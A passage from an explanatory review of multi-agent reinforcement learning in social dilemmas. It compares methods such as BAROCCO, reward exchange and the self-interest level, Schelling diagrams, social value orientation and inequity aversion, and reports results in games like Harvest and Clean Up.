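| Agents | Actor-critic version | Q-learning version |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | about 800 steps | about 800 steps |
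| BAROCCO with the sum, λ = 1 | longer than selfish, but mostly one agent's lifetime | both survive |
| BAROCCO with the minimum, λ = 1 | close to the maximum | both survive |
| Mixed reward, λ = 1 | very poor | worse than selfish |
| Standard COMA or QMIX | very poor | slightly worse than BAROCCO |

In the actor-critic version, the fully social agents let one of them collect all the resources while the other died early. Lowering λ to 0.5 made the agents less social and gave the best result. Both agents survived, so the outcome was fairer as well as more efficient.

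This outcome was a failure of learning, because the total reward is 2 if both agents survive but 0 if one survives and the other dies. The fully social agents had settled on a local optimum, and a selfish component helped them avoid it by giving the exploited agent a reason to resist. In the Q-learning version, the fully social agents didn't get stuck, so lowering λ brought no benefit. As λ fell, performance dropped slightly at first and then sharply at λ = 0.3, when the agents began to fight.

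### Sharing apples in Harvest

Harvest is a commons dilemma in which five agents pick apples for 1,000 steps. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Selfish actor-critic agents collected about 200 apples per episode between them, while BAROCCO agents with the sum and λ = 1 collected more than 800. With the minimum, they collected slightly fewer but shared them much more evenly, as measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same.

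Unlike in Eldorado, more selfishness did not increase the total. In the actor-critic version, the number of apples rose steadily with λ, but so did the risk of an unfair division. In the Q-learning version, agents with λ = 0.9 learned more slowly than fully social ones and collected slightly fewer apples, but divided them much more fairly. An unequal division doesn't lower the total here, so it can be optimal for a fully social group.

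In both versions of Harvest, independent learners trained directly on the sum of rewards collected more apples than BAROCCO, QMIX or COMA. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the added complexity of the centralised methods can hurt performance. This result casts doubt on how much credit assignment matters in practice. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) also found that replacing individual rewards with a team reward did little harm to independent learners in the video game Space Invaders.

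The mixed reward's poor results in Eldorado are also weak evidence for credit assignment. Ivanov and colleagues attribute them to the incentive to die first, which comes from the short-term definition of social value. Harvest episodes have a fixed length, which removes this incentive, and BAROCCO has no advantage over the mixed reward there. The mixed-reward baseline also used λ = 1, a fully shared reward, so the experiments don't compare the two methods at the intermediate weights BAROCCO was designed for.

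The evidence for long-term value is stronger. When the minimum replaced the sum in Harvest, the mixed reward, COMA and QMIX performed far worse, while BAROCCO continued to do well. A designer may not need separate values if the only goal is a high total, but has good reason to learn each agent's return first if the goal is to maximise the return of the worst-off agent.

### Two policies for each agent

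BAROCCO has two values but a single policy. Other methods give each agent two policies, usually so that it can learn useful skills from its own reward before it works for the group.

*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020) uses a self-oriented policy and a team-oriented policy. The self-oriented policy learns only from the returns of the users its agent serves. The team-oriented policy maximises a welfare function that favours the worse off, and its inputs include the self-oriented policy's action probabilities and the current returns of neighbouring agents. An agent can therefore follow the self-oriented policy when it has fallen behind and act less selfishly when it is ahead.

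At the start of training, the agents always act on their self-oriented policies. The probability of doing so falls steadily to zero halfway through, after which only the team-oriented policies learn. Credit assignment is again the reason for keeping the policies apart. The welfare signal combines information from all the agents, and the resulting noise could make an agent unlearn a skill.

One test in BAROCCO is a game in which ten agents of different sizes collect resources. Each resource makes its collector bigger and faster, so agents that already have more tend to gain more. Agents with both policies achieved a higher total and a more equal division than agents that learned only from the welfare function. Replacing the self-oriented policy with an untrained one gave clearly worse results, so the benefit came from the selfish skills and not just from the extra inputs. Gradual switching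 also needed less data than training the two policies one after the other.

In a second test, nine agents each controlled the traffic lights at one junction. Selfish agents, which minimised only the waiting time at their own junction, did worse than a fixed schedule, while the two-policy agents had the lowest waiting times. The method assigns each user to a single agent, and Zimmer and colleagues leave the case of users who depend on several agents to future work. This limits its use in social dilemmas, where the central difficulty is that one agent's choices affect another's return.

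In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train the individual and team policies together. The individual policy acts in the environment during training, and both policies learn from the resulting experience. Early on, a penalty on the difference between them keeps the team policy close to the individual one. As this penalty fades, a second penalty grows and draws the individual policy towards the team policy. After training, the agents use only their team policies.

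The individual rewards in this method are hints that a designer adds, such as a bonus for approaching the prey, so nobody loses if the agents end up ignoring them. The researchers tested what happens when the hints are helpful, misleading or in conflict with the team's goal:

- **Helpful.** Five predators chase two prey. Each gets a reward for touching one, but the team scores only if at least two predators touch the same prey. Agents trained on the team reward alone learned almost nothing.
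- **Misleading.** Four agents look for two landmarks, and each pays a penalty for its distance from the nearest undiscovered one. When the team finds the first landmark, the penalty suddenly jumps, which discourages the discovery. No other method found more than one landmark.
- **Conflicting.** Three agents have to reach a landmark smaller than themselves at the same time, but each loses reward if it collides with another.

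The two-policy method scored highest on team reward in all three tasks. In the predator task, the researchers also tested agents with one policy and two critics, one for each reward. This design resembles BAROCCO's actor-critic version without COMA. These agents did better than agents trained on the summed reward, which supports learning separate values. But they did worse than agents trained on the individual reward alone, because the rare team reward was too hard to learn from and interfered with learning from the individual reward.

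In a simulated football game, the two-policy agents reached an average of six goals per match within 5 million training steps, while every other method took at least 20 million. Agents trained on goals alone eventually scored as many, so in this game the individual rewards sped up learning but did not improve final play.

Both two-policy methods end with a policy for the group's objective, so they suit a designer who sees selfishness as a training aid, like the low team spirit early in OpenAI Five's training. A designer who wants the final agent to act partly for its own reward needs a weight that still applies after training, as λ does in BAROCCO.

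### Combining gradients

An agent can also separate selfish and social value when it updates its policy. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a policy raises an objective fastest. The agent can compute one gradient for its own return and one for each other agent's return, then look for a policy change that improves all the returns.

*Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Le and Ta, 2025) begins with a game in which selfish learning achieves nothing. Two players each choose A or B. Player 1 gets 1 if player 2 chooses A, and player 2 gets 2 if player 1 chooses A. Each gets 0 otherwise. Neither player can affect its own payoff, so both selfish gradients are always zero. Every pair of policies is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though both players do better when they both choose A than when they both choose B. In this game,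 any positive k would make them choose A.

Le and Ta start from the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) to combine the gradients. MGDA follows the shortest weighted average of the gradients. With gradients of (3, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the shortest average puts a weight of 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the second, which gives (0.3, 0.9). A small step in this direction improves both objectives by the same amount. The algorithm computes new weights at every step and stops when no direction improves all objectives. The designer doesn't have to set any weights, but also has no control over which compromise the algorithm reaches.

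MGDA fails in the game above. Player 1's gradient for its own payoff is zero, so the shortest average of its gradients is also zero, and the algorithm stops immediately. The stopping point is only weakly Pareto-optimal for that player: it cannot improve every objective at once, but it could still raise its partner's payoff without lowering its own. Le and Ta's MGDA++ leaves out any gradient whose length is below a small threshold. Each player then follows the gradient for the other's payoff and learns to choose A.

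Le and Ta prove that MGDA++ avoids merely weak solutions when there are two objectives and both are smooth and convex. In that case, a zero gradient means that an objective is already as good as it can be. This usually isn't true of policies in reinforcement learning. An agent that has never found its reward also has a zero gradient, so the algorithm would drop its objective just when it needs improving. More generally, *FERERO* (2024) notes that if the theory guarantees only that an algorithm of this kind reaches a point where no direction improves every objective, its advantage over a weighted sum is unclear.

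Le and Ta limit their claims to cooperative settings, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. In that game, cooperating helps the partner at the agent's own expense, so the agent's two gradients point in opposite directions. The shortest weighted average of the two is zero, and since neither gradient is small, MGDA++ doesn't drop either. Two agents that start by defecting therefore keep defecting. A central learner that adjusted both policies together would move away from defection, because both payoffs rise when both agents cooperate a little more.

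## Commons Harvest and Clean Up: how much selfishness cooperation can bear

Agents can also change their incentives by agreeing to share what they earn. If fishing nations paid each other part of their profits, each would lose less by leaving fish in the sea and gain more when the others had a good catch. Willis and colleagues call such an agreement reward exchange and use it to measure how much selfishness agents can keep and still cooperate.

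### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

In reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i ends up with

$$r'_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

Reward exchange has the same form as the weighted sums in earlier sections, but here agents actually transfer reward to one another. An altruistic agent cares about the others' rewards without receiving any of them. In reward exchange, each agent still maximises only the reward it ends up with, and the group's total stays the same because whatever one agent gives away, another receives.

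If s = 1/n, each agent keeps 1/n of its own reward and receives 1/n of every other agent's, so every agent receives the group's average reward. With seven agents, each would keep a seventh of its own reward and give a seventh to each of the other six. Maximising the average is the same as maximising the total, so s = 1/n amounts to a team reward, with a relative weight k of 1.

The self-interest level s* is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while each still prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. In a social dilemma, cooperating always raises the group's total, so agents prefer to cooperate at s = 1/n. Therefore, s* lies between 1/n and 1.

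In the public goods game, the threshold s* is m/n. A contributed coin pays m/n to each player. After the exchange, the contributor gets a share s of its own payout and (1 − s)/(n − 1) of each other player's, for a total of m/n. A coin it keeps is worth s to it, so it contributes when s is below m/n. With four players and m = 2, s* is 1/2, which corresponds to the threshold of k = 1/3 found earlier.

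Cooperation can also be partial. Suppose four players have four coins each, and the game triples each player's first two coins but only doubles the other two. The players then contribute two coins each when s is between 1/2 and 3/4, and all their coins when s is below 1/2. The self-interest level refers to full cooperation, so it is still 1/2.

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level has a weaker requirement, which is only that a best outcome for the group be an equilibrium. Suppose that in a stag hunt both players get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium between selfish players, so the selfishness level is zero. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because players who expect each other to defect will defect. Reward exchange removes this second equilibrium only when s is below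 2/3, so s* is 2/3.

### Starting from selfish agents

No formula gives s* for a game with thousands of steps, so Willis and colleagues estimate it by training agents in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games for testing social behaviour. Two of the three are larger versions of games described earlier.

Commons Harvest and Clean Up each have seven agents, and an apple is worth 1 in both games. Commons Harvest has six patches of apples, and if the agents pick a patch empty, it never recovers. In Clean Up, apples stop growing when pollution in the river reaches 40%. The third game, Externality Mushrooms, has five agents.

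The method works as follows:

1. Train one agent alone, then add others one at a time until the game is full. All agents keep their whole reward.
2. Introduce reward exchange with a high s and continue training the same agents. Lower s in stages until it reaches 1/n.
3. At the end of each stage, record the group's total reward, and average it over five runs with different random seeds.
4. Find the s with the highest average. The estimate of s* is the largest s whose average is not statistically worse.

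Adding agents gradually lets them learn how the game works before they have to deal with many others. It also makes the test demanding, because the later stages begin with agents that have learned to be selfish. If even these agents come to cooperate at some value of s, cooperation is probably the only stable outcome at that value.

The nine values of s correspond to values of k from 0.05 to 1. Each agent had its own neural network and learned with PPO. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, so the full sequence for seven agents took 288 million steps per run.

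### How far the agents had to share

A single agent in Commons Harvest collected more apples than any larger group. Groups of two to four still managed the patches well, but with five or more agents, the total harvest collapsed. Each agent bears only part of the loss it causes, and that part shrinks as the group grows.

The table gives the group's average total reward, with the standard deviation between runs, for values of s near the estimate.

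| s | k | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.2 | 208 ± 231 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | – | 4,313 ± 504 |

In Commons Harvest, the total jumped from 295 to 540 when s fell from 0.33 to 0.29, so s* is at least 0.29 and below 0.33. Results also varied much less between runs. At higher values of s, some groups had probably recovered while others were still emptying the patches. In Clean Up, the total rose more gradually, and s* is at least 0.25 and below 0.29.

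Agents therefore cooperated fully once another agent's reward counted 0.4 times as much as their own in Commons Harvest and 0.5 times as much in Clean Up. In Commons Harvest, this meant keeping only 29% of their own reward, because the rest was split among six others. Both games required a lower weight k on another agent's reward than the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where the threshold is 2/3.

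The difference between the two games is uncertain. In Clean Up, the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.06 for s = 0.29. Willis and colleagues counted a result as statistically worse if its p-value was below 0.1, so they rejected s = 0.29. With the more common threshold of 0.05, they would have accepted it, and both games would have had the same estimate. Having only five runs also tends to raise the estimate, because a real loss at a high s is harder to distinguish from chance.

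The order of the stages may lower it. By the time s reached 0.29, the agents had trained for five stages since the exchange began, so part of their recovery may have come from the extra training. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or more runs might change the results slightly.

The benchmark also depends on how well the agents learn. Even the cooperating groups in Commons Harvest collected less than a single agent did alone. At s = 1/7, all seven agents would have been better off if six had waited in an empty corner while the seventh picked apples as it had learned to when alone. The estimate therefore shows how much sharing PPO needs to reach its best result, and a better algorithm might need more or less.

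### A full-time cleaner

In one recorded Clean Up run, before reward exchange was introduced, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, then left to pick apples as soon as some appeared. They returned only when the river was so dirty that no more apples grew. At the end of training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples, and all its reward came from its share of the others' apples.

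By then s had fallen to 1/7, so the cleaner earned as much as everyone else. Without any exchange, the cleaner would get nothing, but at s = 0.25 it would still do fairly well. If the group collected 4,613 apples, the cleaner would get 577 and the six pickers an average of 673 each.

Willis and colleagues then checked their estimates by forming new groups of agents that had learned the game alone and training each group at a fixed s from the start. Groups that shared no reward did not learn to cooperate. Groups with a team reward did, but the best results in both games came at s*. This is probably because an agent learns more easily from a reward tied to its own actions, as in the partly selfish teams discussed earlier.

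Groups that kept slightly more than s* also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. This was an easier test, because the groups had not already settled into selfish behaviour. Willis and colleagues still recommend s*, because at a higher s some groups might get stuck in a selfish equilibrium.

### Schelling diagrams

Willis and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to check whether each game is a social dilemma. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced this type of graph in 1973 for choices between two options. One line shows what an agent earns by cooperating and the other shows what it earns by defecting, depending on how many of the other agents cooperate. The table gives the values of both lines for the public goods game with four players, four coins each and m = 2.

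| Others who cooperate | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 |

An agent always earns 2 more by defecting than by cooperating, so it is tempted to defect whatever the others do. Yet each agent gets 8 if all cooperate and only 4 if all defect. The group's total also rises with every additional cooperator, as a social dilemma requires, going from 16 to 32 in steps of 4.

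For Commons Harvest and Clean Up, Willis and colleagues took the cooperators from a run at s* and the defectors from a run without sharing. They tested every mixture of the two and averaged the rewards over 225 episodes.

Commons Harvest passed all the tests for a social dilemma. Defectors usually took the last apple in a patch, and defecting earned more reward than cooperating no matter how many others cooperated. Clean Up was also a dilemma, although cooperators and defectors differed less than one might expect. Both cleaned the river, but cooperators started when it was less polluted. The total reward across all agents jumped when a second cooperator joined, because one agent alone cannot clean the river faster than it gets dirty.

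Each diagram describes only the policies in it, and other policies can give different results. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built faster versions of nine such games and trained cooperators on a full team reward. In their open version of Commons Harvest, an agent earned more by cooperating if everyone else did, and earned more by defecting only when some of the others defected. The motive for defecting was therefore fear of being exploited, whereas Willis and colleagues had also found greed. Cooperators in the newer version left more apples to regrow and tended to hold back when a defector was present, so a single defector did severe damage.

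### The game that was not a dilemma

Externality Mushrooms looks like a social dilemma. Eating a red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. A green one gives 2, divided among all five agents, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3, divided among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones and can serve as a punishment.

However, sharing rewards did not help. The group's total fell slightly as s decreased because, as the Schelling diagram showed, the total was highest when one of the five agents defected. This breaks the first condition for a social dilemma. Agents also generally earned more for themselves by cooperating.

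This happens because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats a green mushroom gives up some reward now, but other agents will eat many of the new green mushrooms, and the first agent gets 0.4 each time. Green mushrooms are therefore the best choice even for a completely selfish agent that looks far enough ahead.

Agents that trained together from scratch never discovered this, because the benefit comes many steps later. They ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and all earned little. Agents introduced one at a time learned better. A lone agent gets the full 2 from a green mushroom, twice the value of a red one, so it learns to eat green mushrooms before it has to share the reward. Poor group results can therefore come from a failure to learn rather than from conflicting interests, and a designer who trained all the agents together from the start could easily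 confuse the two.

### Paying some agents more than others

Sharing equally with everyone can be wasteful if only some of the others affect an agent's reward. In their earlier paper on matrix games, Willis and colleagues therefore let each agent choose how much of its reward to give to each of the others. They define the general self-interest level g* as the largest share of its own reward that every agent can be sure to keep under transfers that make everyone prefer to cooperate.

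Two three-player prisoner's dilemmas differ in how they distribute the benefits of cooperation. In both, a player who defects earns 1, and a player who cooperates gives a total of 3 to others. In the symmetrical version, each of the other two players gets 1.5. In the cyclical version, the next player in a circle gets all 3.

Under equal sharing, s* is 3/5 in both games. At that level, a player who cooperates loses 0.6, its share of the 1 it gives up, and gains 0.6, a fifth of the 3 it gives to others. In the symmetrical game, unequal sharing cannot improve on this, so g* is also 3/5. In the cyclical game, each player can give a quarter of its reward to the player whose cooperation benefits it and nothing to the other. A player who keeps 3/4 of its reward then loses 0.75 by cooperating and gets 0.75 back, so g* is 3/4.

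The advantage grows with the size of the group, as the table shows for the cyclical game.

| Players | s*, sharing equally | k at s* | g*, paying only one other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The table also shows why values of s* are hard to compare across group sizes. The required concern for each other player stays at 1/3, but a player in a larger group shares reward with more players and so can keep less of it. A self-interest level of 0.33 in a group of seven therefore describes the same conflict as 0.75 in a pair.

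Other games fall between these extremes. If everyone affects everyone else but neighbours matter most, players need to share reward only with their nearest neighbours, and in a very large group they can still keep 3/7 of their own. If one player deals with all the others, who don't deal with each other, unequal sharing doesn't raise the minimum. The central player has to give everyone else a reason to cooperate, so it can keep no more than under equal sharing.

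Unequal payments can also assign roles. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total is highest when two players cooperate and one defects. Equal sharing cannot settle who should defect, because it treats all three alike. At s = 3/5, the game has three equally good equilibria, and players who cannot communicate may fail to reach any of them. With unequal payments, they can agree in advance on a defector and make each player prefer its agreed role, but the player that keeps the least keeps only 3/11. A similar problem can arise in Clean Up, where the group needs both cleaners and pickers.

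For matrix games, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best payments. A 17-player game took 86 seconds to solve on a laptop, and the time roughly triples with each additional player. Willis and colleagues leave the general self-interest level of Markov games to future work.

### Keeping agents to the agreement

All of this assumes that agents keep their promises. An agent that receives the others' payments but secretly keeps its own reward is better off, so the exchange needs enforcement. Companies could use a legal contract, and software agents could use a smart contract, a program that makes the payments automatically. The agents also need a currency they all value equally.

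Some agents may not want to agree to the exchange. In the game of chicken that Willis and colleagues use, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 4. A player who is confident that its partner will cooperate expects 4 without the exchange and 3 with it, so it may refuse even though the exchange would guarantee the best total for the pair.

The self-interest level also does not measure fairness. Payments that make everyone cooperate can still leave one player with much more than another, and sometimes several sets of payments work equally well but favour different players. Willis and colleagues suggest measuring the fairness of the final division separately.

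Reward exchange also requires someone to know what each agent has earned. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that can see what happens to others but not the rewards others receive. Each agent uses its own rewards to estimate how well the others are doing. These estimates work as well as the true rewards in some settings but not in others. One complication the paper tests is that agents may value the same thing differently. An agent that cares about others can act on such an estimate, but an enforceable exchange of rewards would need a more reliable record.

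### Later tests of reward exchange

Guo and colleagues trained agents with reward exchange in all nine of their games. They tried k = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, along with fully individual and fully shared reward. The table gives the average returns in six games.

| Game | k = 0 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
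| Harvest, two closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Cooperative mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

The Clean Up results support the earlier finding that fully shared reward is not the best way to train these agents. At k = 0.5, the return was almost twice as high as with fully shared reward, although it varied a lot between runs.

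The results for Commons Harvest agree less well. Willis and colleagues found that k = 0.4 was enough, but at k = 0.5 agents in the open version reached only two thirds of the best return. Guo and colleagues conclude that the open version needs fully shared reward, while the version with closed rooms needs only k = 0.75. They count k as sufficient if agents reach 95% of the best return. At k = 0.75, agents reached 94% in the open version and 96% in the closed one, so the two versions differ less than this conclusion suggests.

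In the mining game, agents can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, or join others to mine gold for 8 each. Each miner already gains a lot from cooperating, which fits with the small amount of sharing they needed. Gift refinement is more puzzling. An agent can give a token to another agent, who receives three of the same value, so giving should be worthwhile once k is above 1/3. Yet returns kept rising up to k = 1. Guo and colleagues suggest that the incentive to free-ride is especially strong, but the payoffs alone don't explain why it would persist at k = 0.5. The agents may have found it hard to learn the value of giving.

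Reward exchange also helped in the mushroom game, though it hadn't in the version Willis and colleagues used. The two papers describe different rules for orange mushrooms, which destroy red ones in the older version and reduce every agent's reward by 0.2 in the newer one. Guo and colleagues also don't describe introducing agents one at a time, so sharing rewards may have helped their agents discover something that the agents in the older version had learned alone.

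These values of k are not estimates of s*, and Guo and colleagues leave estimating it to future work. They didn't use a statistical test, and their three intermediate values are far apart. Their software runs Clean Up about 50 to 140 times faster than the original, which would allow many more runs and should make a more careful estimate practical.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) extends Clean Up and Harvest to open-ended versions and again uses Schelling diagrams to confirm that both are dilemmas. Its agents are language models that can make tools and keep notes between trials. In the cleaning game, several models cleaned at first but cleaned less in later trials. Their notes suggest that some credited a successful trial mainly to picking and decided to leave the cleaning to others.

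## Social value orientation: agents that aim for a division of reward

An agent with a fixed weight on others' rewards values their gains equally whether it is ahead of them or behind, but people often care about the division itself. Psychologists call a person's preference about how to divide resources between themselves and others their social value orientation, and express it as an angle. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) built agents that aim for a particular angle.

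### The reward angle

Put an agent's own reward $r_i$ on the horizontal axis of a graph and the social reward, here the average reward $\bar r_{-i}$ of all the other agents, on the vertical axis. The reward angle is the direction of the resulting point:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle and maximises its own reward minus a penalty for missing the target:

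$$r_i - w\,\lvert\theta_{\text{target}}-\theta\rvert$$

The weight w sets the size of the penalty for missing the target angle. Agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so the angle would fluctuate sharply if it were calculated from a single step. McKee and colleagues therefore calculate it from running totals in which older rewards count for less.

The angle depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so (1, 1) and (3, 3) are equally good divisions. This can lead an agent to prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone. With a target of 45° and w = 5, (1, 1) scores 1 and (2, 5) scores about 0, although both agents get more in the second. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights never prefers an outcome that is worse for everyone.

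The angle also doesn't depend on how reward is divided among the others. If an agent in a group of five earns 3 while the others earn 12, 0, 0 and 0, the others' average is 3. An agent with a target angle of 45° would meet its target exactly in this position, although three members of its group earn nothing.

### Aiming and weighing

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the same name for a different objective:

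$$r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta$$

This is an ordinary weighted sum with its weights written in terms of θ. In a group of n players, k = tan θ/(n − 1), so θ = 45° gives k = 1 for two players and k = 1/4 for five.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how much the two objectives differ. If its partner cooperates, an agent with a 45° target scores 3 for cooperating, because equal payoffs are on target. It scores 5 − 0.785w for defecting, because (5, 0) misses the target by 45°, or 0.785 radians. The agent therefore cooperates when w is above about 2.55. If its partner defects, the agent scores −0.785w for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects whatever the value of w.

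The thresholds found earlier for the weighted sum, k = 1/4 and k = 2/3, correspond to angles of about 14° and 34°. Above 34°, the agent that maximizes the weighted sum cooperates with both kinds of partner. The table compares the two objectives at four angles, with w = 5 for the agent that aims for a division of reward.

| Angle | Aims for the angle: partner cooperates / defects | Weighted sum: partner cooperates / defects |
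|---|---|---|
| 0° | defects / defects | defects / defects |
| 20° | defects / defects | defects / cooperates |
| 45° | cooperates / defects | cooperates / cooperates |
| 75° | cooperates / cooperates | cooperates / cooperates |

If two agents each maximize a weighted sum of rewards at 45°, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome. If they instead aim for a 45° division of reward, mutual defection is also stable because it too gives them equal payoffs. This turns their game into a stag hunt, and if both start by defecting, neither can improve its objective by switching to cooperation alone.

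An agent that aims for a division of reward can also settle on a compromise that no agent maximizing a weighted sum would select. Suppose its target is 22.5°, w = 3, and it meets the same cooperative partner many times. If the angle depends on average payoffs, the agent does best by cooperating about 54% of the time, which gives it 3.92 per round and its partner 1.62. In a single round, both choices miss the target by 22.5°, so it defects for the higher reward.

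The weighted-sum version is common in research on driving, where a car may try to infer from another driver's movements how cooperative that driver is. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) studies this version in two-player games with quadratic costs. The equilibrium depends on both players' angles, and in some of these games the players' actions grow without limit as the angles approach certain values, so more concern for the other player doesn't always move the pair smoothly towards a better outcome.

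### Envy and guilt

The idea of penalising an unwelcome division is older than the reward angle. Hughes and colleagues took a model of inequity aversion from behavioural economics and adapted it to Markov games. In a single round with N players, agent i's utility is

$$r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

The first penalty applies when others earn more than the agent, and the second when they earn less. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. For Markov games, Hughes and colleagues replace the rewards in the penalties with running totals in which older rewards count for less, a technique that McKee and colleagues later adopted.

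In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, an agent with β above 0.4 cooperates with a cooperator, because defecting scores 5 − 5β and cooperating scores 3. It defects against a defector whatever its α. An agent with a 45° target behaves the same way. The relative weight k is β/(1 − β) while the agent is ahead and −α/(1 + α) while it is behind, so the agent values its partner's gains until the partner overtakes it, and then counts them as losses.

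The experiments used groups of five in versions of Cleanup and Harvest where an agent can fine another, at a cost of 1 to itself and 50 to its target. Guilt and envy worked in different games:

- **Cleanup.** When all five agents felt guilt, two of them cleaned consistently and the group's return was high. Envy didn't help, because fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.
- **Harvest.** A single envious agent was enough to sustain the apples, because it fined agents that took too many. But the fines used up a large part of what the group gained. Guilt in all five agents brought only a small improvement.

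Hughes and colleagues argue that the penalties work partly as an early warning. Overpicking yields apples immediately but causes a shortage only much later, so the connection is hard to learn. Guilt or a fine comes almost immediately. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β would be far too small in the prisoner's dilemma, but it works in these games because the reward for an apple stays in the fading total for many steps and adds to the penalty at each one.

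A simpler test shows a drawback of envy. Two players are in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player has a button that removes the richer player's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained nothing from doing so. Guilty agents pressed a different button that gave their own apples away.

### Altruism and fairness in one utility

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine a weighted sum with a preference for equality. For two agents with positive returns $R_{\text{self}}$ and $R_{\text{other}}$, the utility is

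$$\left(a\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho}+(1-a)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

At ρ = 1 this function is a weighted sum, and lower values of ρ favour more equal outcomes, as with the generalised means used for welfare functions. The agents apply the function to the returns that follow an action, whereas inequity-averse agents react to rewards already received.

For Cleanup, the researchers chose a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, these values also produce an agent that cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. The choice against a defector is close, since cooperating scores 0.84 and defecting scores 1. With the same a and ρ = 1, cooperating would score 3.5, so the concern for fairness stops the agent from helping a defector.

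They trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. The table shows the number of runs, out of ten, in which both agents did a substantial share of the cleaning, and the pair's total reward per step.

| Objective | Runs in which both cleaned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 0.31 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.14 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 | 0.18 |
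| Own reward | 0 | 0.12 |

With the last two objectives, one agent did all the cleaning and the other picked apples. Making the agents more altruistic increased total cleaning. Lowering ρ didn't change that total, but it made the agents share the work and the apples more equally. The advantage was smaller when the beam always worked: both agents cleaned in six runs instead of nine. The researchers had also searched for good values of a and ρ in each game before making these comparisons.

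### Groups with the same target and groups with different ones

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest whose apples grow in separate patches. They drew five agents at random for each 1,000-step episode, so each agent had to cope with changing partners.

In each game, 12 populations had a uniform target, with four at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°. Another 80 were mixed, with targets drawn from normal distributions whose means ranged from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. The table gives the average return and equality for each type of population. An equality of 1 means that all agents earned the same. The returns appear to be totals for all 30 agents, because they fit the medians reported alongside them only if they are totals.

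| Targets | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
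| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

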